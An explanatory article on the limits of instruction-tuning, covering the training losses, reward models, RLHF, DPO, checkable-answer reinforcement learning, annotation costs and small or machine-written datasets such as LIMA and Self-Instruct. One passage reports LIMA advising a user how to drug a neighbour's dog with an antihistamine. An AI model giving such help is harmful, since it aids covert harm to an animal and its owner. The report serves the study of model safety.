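# The limits of instruction-tuning: labelled-data cost, memorisation and hallucination

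## What instruction-tuning and preference-based training are

Instruction-tuning is a stage in training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer takes a model that can already predict text and trains it further on instructions paired with good answers, until it gives similar answers itself. This stage is also commonly called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Chen and Arora (2024) point out in their Princeton lecture *Instruction Tuning* that, since ChatGPT, people have also come to see it as the first stage of post-training, the work that turns a general text predictor into a usable assistant.

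Three criticisms of instruction-tuning recur. Good example answers are expensive to collect, which Yang presents as the obvious limitation in *Post-training*, a Stanford lecture. The model may memorise the examples, reproducing them or their surface patterns without learning the task. It may also learn to hallucinate, presenting false or unsupported statements as fact. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes memorisation and hallucination as the two possible results of training a model on an answer it has not already learned.

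The usual alternative to instruction-tuning is preference-based training, where the model learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. People who argue for it often cite results from a different method, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in general text. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Goldberg notes that a base model may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important, since all of these follow questions in ordinary writing.

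When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of the base model GPT-3, it included a sample of GPT-3's response to a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", then the same request for relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is useless as an answer but reasonable as a prediction of text, because a line like that on a web page may well belong to a list of exercises.

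*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, attributes language models' failures to follow instructions to their training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making the model bigger does not by itself close that gap. A skilled user can get around it by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer, but most people want to ask for what they need directly.

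Further training closes much of the gap, and surprisingly little is needed. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this training as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. This is an inference from the relative amounts of training, not a measurement of what the model learned. If it is roughly right, most of what an assistant can state as fact comes from the base model, and instruction-tuning mainly changes how it responds.

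### The instruction-tuning loss

The training data are demonstrations: an instruction x together with a model answer y, which a person or another language model has written. Training adjusts the model to make a number called the loss smaller. Chen and Arora write it as a sum over the n tokens of the answer:

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to n

Here p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to the i-th token of the demonstration, with the instruction and the earlier answer tokens in front of it. The formula is the one from the original training, on different text. (Some developers count the tokens of the instruction in the sum as well; the common choice is the answer alone.)

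Suppose the instruction is "Who wrote Middlemarch?" and the demonstration has three tokens: "George", "Eliot" and a marker that ends the answer. Say the base model gives "George" a probability of 0.2, because it might equally go on with another quiz question. After "George" it gives "Eliot" 0.9, and after that it gives the end marker 0.5, because web text tends to run on. With natural logarithms the loss is

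−log 0.2 − log 0.9 − log 0.5 ≈ 1.61 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 2.41

If training raises the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.98 and 0.95, the loss drops to about 0.29. Most of the improvement comes from "George", where the model starts to answer, and from the end marker, where it stops. The model already gave "Eliot" a very high probability.

Two features of this formula matter for the complaints. First, the model never writes anything during this training. When it predicts the second token, it is given the demonstration's first token, "George", whatever it would have written there itself. Second, the loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gives to the demonstration's token. Yang uses the example of a sentence calling Avatar a fantasy TV show. If the model gives "fantasy" a probability of 0.4, the loss at that position is 0.92, whether the remaining 0.6 is on "adventure", which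 is nearly right, or on "musical", which is badly wrong. For tasks such as writing a story, which have no single right answer, the loss still treats one particular story as the target.

Goldberg considers the objection that there are many valid ways to phrase an answer, but he is not convinced that this is a core problem, because supervised training works very well in practice. He gives more weight to the lack of negative feedback. The model is shown demonstrations of what to do, but never one of its own answers marked wrong.

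### Comparisons and the reward model

Preference-based training uses comparisons between answers. A model, usually one that has already been instruction-tuned, writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one without having to write an answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

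Labellers compare answers instead of marking each one out of ten because people's marks are noisy. In Yang's example, a summary of an earthquake report could get 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2, and she recommends pairs because people judge them more consistently. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To collect comparisons faster, they had labellers rank between four and nine answers at once, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

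People cannot sit inside the training run and judge every answer, so developers train a second model to predict their verdicts. This is the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs by taking an instruction-tuned model, removing its last layer and having it output a single number r for a prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns two such scores into a probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

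P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the labeller did prefer A, the reward model's loss on that pair is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). If it scores A one point above B, it predicts A with 73% probability and the loss is 0.31. If it scores A one point below B, the prediction is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

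The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding five to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. The model predicts which answers labellers prefer, so whether an answer is true affects its score only to the extent that labellers notice and care.

### RLHF and the penalty for drifting

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model now writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would go wrong, so the objective has a second term. Write p for the model in training and p₀ for the instruction-tuned model it started from. RLHF then maximises

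average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

with the average taken over prompts and over answers that p itself generates. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y | x) · log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)], summed over all possible answers y

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that were unlikely under the starting model. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the starting model gives each 50%. If training shifts the split to 90/10, the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

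The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. If the reward model scores the two answers 1 and 0, the best trade-off with β = 1 is a split of about 73/27, beyond which the penalty rises faster than the reward. With β = 0.1, the penalty is ten times weaker, and the optimum puts more than 99.99% of the probability on the higher-scoring answer.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a language model whose answers differ too much from these can get high scores for text no labeller would like. Second, the penalty keeps some variety in the answers, whereas training for reward alone could lead the model to repeat a single high-scoring answer.

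Preference-based training updates the model much as instruction-tuning does. Instruction-tuning moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of a demonstration. In the simplest version of preference-based training, which Yang derives, the model samples an answer, and training moves the parameters in the direction that raises that answer's log-probability, scaled by the answer's reward. If the reward is negative, the update moves them in the opposite direction. The algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adds a limit on how much any one update can change the model.

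### DPO: the same goal without the reward model

RLHF is cumbersome because it uses several models at once and has to generate text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same optimum more directly for a fixed set of comparisons.

The derivation begins with the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

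Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Put in the two-answer example with β = 1 and out comes the 73/27 split.) Computing Z(x) for real answers is hopeless, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the equation can run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, for a pair in which people preferred A to B:

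DPO loss = −log σ( β log [p(A)/p₀(A)] − β log [p(B)/p₀(B)] )

At the start, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. Each step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, and pairs that the model currently orders wrongly are weighted more heavily. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

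The DPO loss depends on how much more likely the preferred answer is than the rejected one, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood drops faster. In the original experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO, but the models had only up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

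### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A program can check the answers to some prompts. If a prompt asks for 17 × 24, a few lines of code can give 1 point for 408 and 0 for anything else. If it asks for a function, a program can run unit tests on the function. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced RLVR as a new final stage of training. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) defines it as training in which the reward comes from the correctness of the answer or the result of a test, rather than from a learned reward model.

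This method works much like RLHF. The model writes an answer and receives a score at the end, often with a KL penalty. The difference is that a program scores the answer instead of a learned model, which is how Verma (2026) distinguishes the two in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's self-published book. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that every prompt in the Mellum 2 models' reinforcement learning data allowed an unambiguous check, so the developers skipped the reward model and the noise it would have introduced.

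The difference matters for truthfulness because a reward model may give a decent score to a tidy, confident, wrong answer of 418, while the program gives it no reward. No program can check a condolence letter, however, and many factual questions fall between these two cases. Older writing blurs the distinction. Goldberg, for example, uses "RL" for any method with an external scoring function, whether the scorer is a person, a trained model or an automatic comparison with a reference answer. An argument for RL in that broad sense does not automatically apply to training on preferences.

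### Whose answers the model trains on

In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort all these methods by where the training text comes from. Training is on-policy when the current model generated the answers it trains on, and off-policy when the answers come from elsewhere, including an earlier version of the same model. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning word for the model that acts.

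| Method | Source of the answers | Source of the signal | Usual type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuning | People or another model | The demonstration, token by token | Off-policy |
| RLHF | The current model | A reward model's score | On-policy |
| DPO | A fixed set of pairs | People's choice within each pair | Off-policy |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | The current model | An automatic test | On-policy |

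DPO is hard to classify by whether the model trains on its own answers. In the textbook recipe, the starting model writes both answers in every pair, so training begins with its own answers. Those answers then stay fixed while the model changes. In practice, many developers reuse public datasets that another model produced. *Tulu 3* used both sources, comparing answers from its own instruction-tuned model with those from other models.

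The instruction-tuning loss can also be used on-policy. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports an attempt to shorten models' reasoning without losing accuracy. The model wrote eight answers per question, a filter kept the correct ones under a length limit, and the model trained on those with the ordinary loss, sampling new answers throughout training. Answers became shorter and accuracy held. A second version used the same filter and loss but generated its data in large batches, each covering the equivalent of fifty steps, so the text was always somewhat out of date. It shortened answers only modestly and lost a lot of accuracy. The comparison shows that "on-policy" describes the training data rather than the loss formula, though it covers only one narrow task, and the filter selects correct answers much as a checkable reward would.

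It also makes comparisons between methods hard to interpret. Replacing instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes whose text the model trains on, but it also changes the objective, the source of supervision and how often feedback arrives (once per token or once per answer). *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) warns that effects people credit to on-policy data may come from any of these other changes.

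### Why developers use several stages

Developers rarely have to choose just one of these methods. InstructGPT's training used demonstrations, then a reward model, then PPO. *Tulu 3* used instruction-tuning, then preference tuning, then training on checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), another open project, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning for both its reasoning model and its ordinary assistant. Mellum 2 was instruction-tuned and then trained on checkable answers. Even DPO is designed to start from an instruction-tuned model, and when none is available, Rafailov and colleagues create a substitute by first training on the preferred answers alone.

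In an early test of what each training stage adds to the one before it, Ouyang and colleagues found that their own labellers liked GPT-3's raw output least, liked it better with a carefully written prompt, better again after training on demonstrations, and best after training on comparisons. The ranking is clear, but it measures labeller preference, which the last stage trained the model to satisfy. A model can therefore rank higher without memorising or inventing less.

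## What human-written demonstrations cost

Before a developer can instruction-tune a model, somebody has to write the answers. Each demonstration covers only one instruction, and Ouyang and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive to have people supervise a model on every task it performs. The model therefore has to generalise from its examples to everything else users ask for, and the cost depends on how many examples, and what kind, it needs to do that well.

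### The first collections reused old data

Early instruction sets were cheap because most of the answers already existed. FLAN and T0 in 2021, and Super-NaturalInstructions in 2022, added written instructions to datasets from earlier language research, on tasks such as classification and question answering. A researcher could write a few instructions for a task and attach them to thousands of existing examples.

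The collections covered so many tasks because variety seemed to help. Ouyang and colleagues describe a consistent finding that training on a range of tasks with instructions improves a model's performance on tasks left out of the training. According to a University of Edinburgh lecture on instruction-tuning, performance on new tasks rises with the number of training tasks, while the number of examples has little influence. If so, developers should pay for new kinds of task rather than more examples of the same kind. A first request to draft a resignation letter may improve a model much more than a thousandth film review labelled "positive" or "negative".

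The older datasets had the wrong mix of tasks for a chatbot. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, using about a million examples from each, and compared both models with one they had fine-tuned on roughly 13,000 demonstrations of their own. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's answer only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8%. One likely reason is that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, against 57% for brainstorming and open-ended writing. The test favoured OpenAI's own dataset, since the test prompts came from the same customer base as some of its training prompts. Still, the new demonstrations, which cost money to produce, yielded the preferred model with about one-eightieth as many examples.

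### How much data InstructGPT and Llama 2 used

InstructGPT's training set had 12,725 demonstrations. Labellers wrote the prompts for 11,295 of them, and the other 1,430 prompts came from customers. The demonstrations contained fewer separate ideas than this, because labellers often wrote one general instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers built multiple training items from it by sampling different sets of examples. The answers were often very short, with a median of 18 tokens (about a sentence) for labellers' prompts and 39 tokens for customers' prompts.

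The comparisons covered 33,207 training prompts, with 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs in total. These pairs overlap heavily. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, it follows that A ranks above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The reinforcement learning stage then used another 31,144 prompts, which needed no labels.

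Meta went further in the same direction with its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on them, its researchers began with public instruction data but found much of what was available too uniform and too poor in quality, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of these examples and commissioned their own, and the results improved notably with far fewer examples. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, having concluded that tens of thousands were enough. (They compared this with LIMA, a 2023 study that got good results from a small, clean set.)

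Meta shifted its spending from handwritten answers to comparisons after checking 180 examples. The instruction-tuned model's answers were often competitive with those annotators had written by hand, so paying for more handwritten answers of the same standard looked like poor value. Meta's annotators went on to make 1,418,091 comparisons.

*WebGPT* (2021) describes a third project, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, with a less lopsided mix of data. OpenAI collected around 6,000 demonstrations of people using a browser to research and write an answer, and around 21,500 comparisons between model-written answers.

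| Project | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Comparisons per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 12,725 | 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, from 33,207 rankings | 16 to 94 |
| *WebGPT* | about 6,000 | about 21,500 | 3.6 |
| *Llama 2* | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | 51 |

Many of Meta's researchers initially preferred demonstrations, which give the model something to learn from at every token, but experience led the team to call reinforcement learning highly effective, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". They argued that annotators vary a lot as writers, and that a model imitating them also learns from their worst work and can't perform better than the best of them. They added that people can often recognise a better answer than they could write themselves.

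The first two points follow fairly directly from how instruction-tuning works, but the report gives no prices or working hours, so the remark about cost is a judgement from people who knew what the work had cost. The remark is also slightly surprising given that Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons. It needed so many partly because the reward model's accuracy could drop quickly as the chat model's answers changed. Meta therefore collected new comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest models, over five successive versions. The reward model was still improving with more data when the project ended.

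### The work in one demonstration and one comparison

Someone writing a demonstration first needs an instruction. If it comes from a user, the writer has to work out what the user wanted, and InstructGPT's labellers skipped prompts that were too unclear. Otherwise, the writer has to invent a request that differs from those already in the set. The writer then has to write the answer. A factual answer needs checking, and a careful developer has a second person review it, because the model learns to reproduce every error in it.

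Annotators who compare answers don't have to write one, but they often still have to do most of the other work. Meta's annotators wrote the prompt for every comparison, chose between two answers, and recorded how much better their choice was. To pick the more accurate of two factual answers, an annotator has to check both.

How much time annotators save by comparing answers instead of writing them depends on the task. For *WebGPT*, a demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10. The difference was small because annotators had to judge whether trustworthy sources supported each answer, which is slow no matter who wrote it.

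Summaries of fiction are quicker to judge than to write. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers estimated that labellers spent 2.5 minutes reading a passage, 4 minutes writing a summary and 1.5 minutes comparing two summaries. They also estimated that comparisons were three times as fast to collect as demonstrations. That ratio depends on how reading time is counted. If every label needed a fresh reading, a demonstration would take 6.5 minutes and a comparison 4, making comparisons only 1.6 times as fast. The ratio is close to three if reading time is excluded, or if a labeller reads a passage once and then makes several comparisons. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) also reports that annotators were much faster at choosing between two summaries than at writing an ideal one.

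Comparisons also need supervision, which isn't counted in the time taken to make each one. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, labellers completed paid training on a shared set of summaries. Before comparing two summaries, they wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the original post. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a common pool so that the researchers could measure agreement, and they sometimes did the task themselves as a further check. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most comparisons still had only one labeller, because a second opinion cost too much.

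### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative, and the times in minutes are invented. Suppose a developer wants data on everyday questions about tenancy law and can hire either generalists at $30 an hour or specialists at $110 an hour.

| Step | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Think of the question and write it | 3 min | 3 min |
| Write the answer | 12 min | none |
| Read two answers and choose | none | 4 min |
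| Check the facts | 5 min | 5 min |
| Review by a second person | 4 min | 1 min |
| Total | 24 min | 13 min |
| Cost at $30 an hour | $12.00 | $6.50 |
| Cost at $110 an hour | $44.00 | $23.83 |

Here a demonstration costs 1.8 times as much as a comparison. The hourly rate makes no difference to that ratio, but the amount of shared work does. If both kinds of label need s minutes of the same preparation and checking, and then d minutes for a demonstration or c minutes for a comparison, the ratio is

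(s + d) / (s + c)

In the table, s is 8, d is 16 and c is 5. If users supply the questions and there are no facts to check, s falls to zero and the ratio rises to 3.2. If a question takes an hour to devise and verify, as a hard medical case might, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Comparisons therefore save more on easy material than on the difficult factual questions where expert time is most expensive.

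Demonstrations can cost more than comparisons per label but less in total. At $30 an hour, Llama 2's 27,540 demonstrations would cost about $330,000 and its 1,418,091 comparisons about $9.2 million. These are not Meta's actual costs, but the gap is too wide for the details to matter much. The totals would match only if each comparison cost about 23 cents, which pays for less than half a minute of work at the same rate.

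### Which label is the better buy

The data counts above cast doubt on the idea that demonstrations are the costly part of training. Goldberg instead complained in 2023 that reinforcement learning had long been impractical for most developers because a person had to judge every training sample, which he called "both expensive and extremely slow".

Goldberg's complaint applies to training in which people score each answer as the model produces it, and a reward model avoids much of the problem. He proposed having a second model check whether a generated answer means the same as a human-written reference answer. That would remove people from the training loop, but the developer would still have to pay people to write the reference answers, which are themselves demonstrations.

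Meta bought the preference comparisons for Llama 2 because they kept improving the model. The totals do not show that preference-based training is poor value, because they do not show what the same money would have achieved if spent on demonstrations. Finding that out would take an experiment with a fixed budget.

The book-summarising project tested demonstrations alone against a mix of demonstrations and comparisons. The same trained labellers produced both kinds of data, so the results can't be explained by one group being more careful than the other. Researchers instruction-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on increasing numbers of demonstrations. They also took versions trained on some demonstrations and applied reinforcement learning, using a similar number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 of each did about as well as instruction-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations,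 and with 10,000 of each it did significantly better than instruction-tuning on 20,000.

The case for comparisons is stronger when labour is counted in hours. If a comparison takes a third as long as a demonstration, 10,000 of each need only about two-thirds as much labour as 20,000 demonstrations, and the mix produced the better model. But this result comes from one task, summarising short passages of fiction, where a labeller can read everything needed to judge the answer. Training on comparisons also takes more compute. For the largest InstructGPT model, reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much as instruction-tuning, although both took little compared with the original training of GPT-3.

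*WebGPT* found similarly weak returns from extra demonstrations. Doubling their number raised the model's reward score by about 0.13 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that model would beat one trained on half as many demonstrations only about 53% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the comparisons gave the largest model a 58% win rate over its instruction-tuned version. Having the instruction-tuned model write 64 answers and using the reward model to pick one gave a higher win rate, 68%, but it requires generating 64 answers to every question.

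Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested the trade-off most systematically, in *Balancing the Budget*. They fixed the total number of training examples, at sizes from 100 to 20,000, and varied the share of demonstrations from none to all in steps of a quarter. The rest were comparisons, which they used for DPO. They repeated this for summarisation, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics, in more than 1,000 training runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

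Demonstrations alone worked best below about 1,000 examples. As the number of examples grew beyond that, the best results came from making a larger share of them comparisons. The mix could matter more than the total. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples that were 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 that were 75% demonstrations.

Dropping demonstrations altogether hurt results, most clearly in mathematics. The base model tended to reply with a bare number or phrase, while the training data set out the reasoning step by step. DPO penalises drifting from the base model, which made it hard to teach a format that the base model hardly ever used. Spending even less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations taught the model the format, giving DPO a starting point it could improve on, and raised results on a standard set of school maths problems by 15 to 20%.

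Those results are based on equal costs for both kinds of label, so Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the price. The published prices they found for human work were $0.50 to $1 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, so the two cost about the same and a demonstration can be cheaper. They then tried ratios ranging from demonstrations costing ten times as much as comparisons to comparisons costing five times as much as demonstrations. At most of these ratios, it was best to start with some demonstrations and then use mainly comparisons. It was worth spending a larger share of the budget on demonstrations only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

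This is good evidence that a developer shouldn't spend everything on demonstrations, but weaker evidence of what a serious expert dataset costs. At $30 an hour, 67 cents pays for 80 seconds of work, far too little to check a legal or medical answer. The study also assumed that the prompts already existed, used machine-written data for its mathematics experiments, and relied on a language model to judge summaries and helpfulness. In mathematics, even the best mix was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

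### What expert annotators earned in 2025 and 2026

Prices under a dollar are for quick work by generalists. By 2025, AI laboratories were also paying doctors, lawyers and scientists for their time, and companies such as Mercor and Surge AI had grown large by recruiting these experts for them.

Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business article from 2026. Its advertisements offer doctors $110 to $250 and lawyers $60 to $150. The average AI trainer in the wider market earns $31, according to salary data Mercor compiled, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives examples of Mercor's rates, including up to $45 an hour for a video editor and up to $250 for a dermatologist.

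Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an Arabic article that draws on American press reports, mentions higher rates in Surge AI listings, at $300 to $500 an hour for management consultants and investment bankers and up to $1,000 for venture capital partners. It puts Mercor's average at about $105, close to the other figure, and its rate for some general tasks at about $50.

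These are mostly advertised rates and companies' own averages, so they probably overstate what workers earn. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, reports a 12.5-fold gap between the best- and worst-paying platforms in law, medicine and finance, which pay $300 and $24 an hour. Dagens PS reports that some workers said they earned as little as €3 an hour labelling data, after a company had advertised for Swedish speakers at €26 or more.

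Estimates of total spending are rougher. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruitment company's blog post, cites Time magazine for a figure of about $1 billion a year at each major laboratory. Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, which makes a figure of that size believable, but neither number comes from a laboratory's accounts.

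It is also impossible to say how much of this money goes on demonstrations. One Mercor contractor in Mint's article wrote captions for video clips, which a developer could use as demonstrations, and also rated the quality of generated videos, which is closer to preference data. Dagens PS describes experts who write clinical cases, legal questions and maths problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer. Their work can supply demonstrations, but it can equally supply test questions or problems for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The billion-dollar figure includes all of these kinds of work, so it is not the price of instruction-tuning alone.

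The work also gets harder as the models improve, because a question the model can already answer wastes an expert's time. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, said he had devised problems he was sure no model would solve for two years. He gave them to the latest version of ChatGPT and had the answer in half an hour.

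## Smaller datasets and machine-written answers

A developer who can't afford tens of thousands of handwritten demonstrations can collect fewer of them, have a language model write them, or have a model make the comparisons that people would otherwise make. Each option saves a lot of money but has a drawback that the people who rate the finished model often don't notice.

### LIMA's thousand examples

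The best-known attempt at instruction-tuning with very little data came from Meta and three universities. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons or reinforcement learning.

Most of the answers were already online, so they cost nothing to write. The researchers took 400 from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer forums), 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the last 200 themselves. They put their effort into choosing the answers, keeping one from Stack Exchange only if it had a score of at least 10 from readers, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and was not written in the first person. They made the questions as varied as possible but kept the answers in the consistent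 style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. Even so, this is a strong result for a dataset less than a tenth the size of InstructGPT's. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers and judged half to be excellent and six to be failures.

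To find out what made the small dataset work, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange for quality raised the grade by half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions also worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference.

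However, a few examples of the right kind could make a large difference. LIMA's fine-tuning data initially contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 example dialogues, it failed on only one of 46 turns.

The small dataset also left gaps, with only 13 prompts that had some malicious or toxic element. LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but did worse when the harmful intent was only implied. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep the dog quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and described the side effects. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that the mental effort of building such a dataset is hard to scale up.

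### Does fine-tuning mainly teach style?

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

LIMA's success fits this idea but is a weak test of it. If a model writes good answers after training on 1,000 examples, it probably already had most of what those answers required. More examples might still help on harder tasks.

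*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested this with mathematics and with questions that require combining several facts. Training on 100 examples was enough to fix most problems of style and format. The model's answers were still wrong, though a casual reader might have thought it had learned the task. Its reasoning kept improving with more examples. With Llama 3 8B, the total number of mistakes followed the number of reasoning errors almost exactly (r² of 0.98 for mathematics and 0.99 for the multi-fact questions, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit with formatting errors was looser, at 0.93 and 0.83. These results don't settle whether the extra examples taught the model to reason or to use reasoning it already had, and the paper allows for both.

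*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of a trained assistant's behaviour that the paper classes as superficial, and added only that part to a base model. On one 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced a toxicity score to zero, but raised accuracy on school maths problems only from about 4% to 14%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 34% to 66%. The fully trained assistant still scored higher on maths and TruthfulQA.

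The hypothesis therefore holds up well for tone, layout and refusing harmful requests, but less well for reasoning and factual accuracy. It is also vague, because "almost all" could mean many things. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) is an attempt to make it precise. A developer with a small budget can use a thousand good examples to produce a model that behaves like an assistant, but making it better at mathematics is likely to take more.

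### Self-Instruct: a model writes its own training data

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write the instructions as well as the answers. Because GPT-3 is a base model, their procedure turns every step into a pattern to continue:

1. People write 175 varied tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. These tasks form the starting pool.
2. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and puts them in a numbered list. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
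3. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, after seeing 31 examples of that decision.
4. GPT-3 writes worked examples for the instruction. It normally writes an input and then the answer. For classification it writes the label first and then an input to match, because otherwise most inputs get the same label. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any.
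5. The program removes faulty examples and any instruction too similar to one already in the pool. The rest join the pool, and the process returns to step 2.

The similarity test uses ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n, the score is

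2L / (m + n)

An instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. This guarantees varied wording, but an instruction that repeats the meaning of another can still get in. Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea". "Write a short poem about the sea" scores 12/13, or 0.92, so the program rejects it. "Compose some verses on the ocean" scores 2/12, or 0.17, so the program accepts it as a new task.

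The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, for about $600 in OpenAI charges. One researcher checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a sensible task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Everything was right in 54% of the examples.

Training on this data still raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score against the reference answers (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 6.8 to 39.9 on unfamiliar tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. On 252 new instructions about everyday uses such as writing emails, the newly trained GPT-3's share of acceptable answers was only 5 percentage points below that InstructGPT model's.

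A model can learn a lot from data that is wrong nearly half the time. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty examples were partly correct or at least in the right format. GPT-3's main problem was producing irrelevant, repetitive text and failing to stop at a sensible point, and training on even a wrong answer of reasonable length can help with that.

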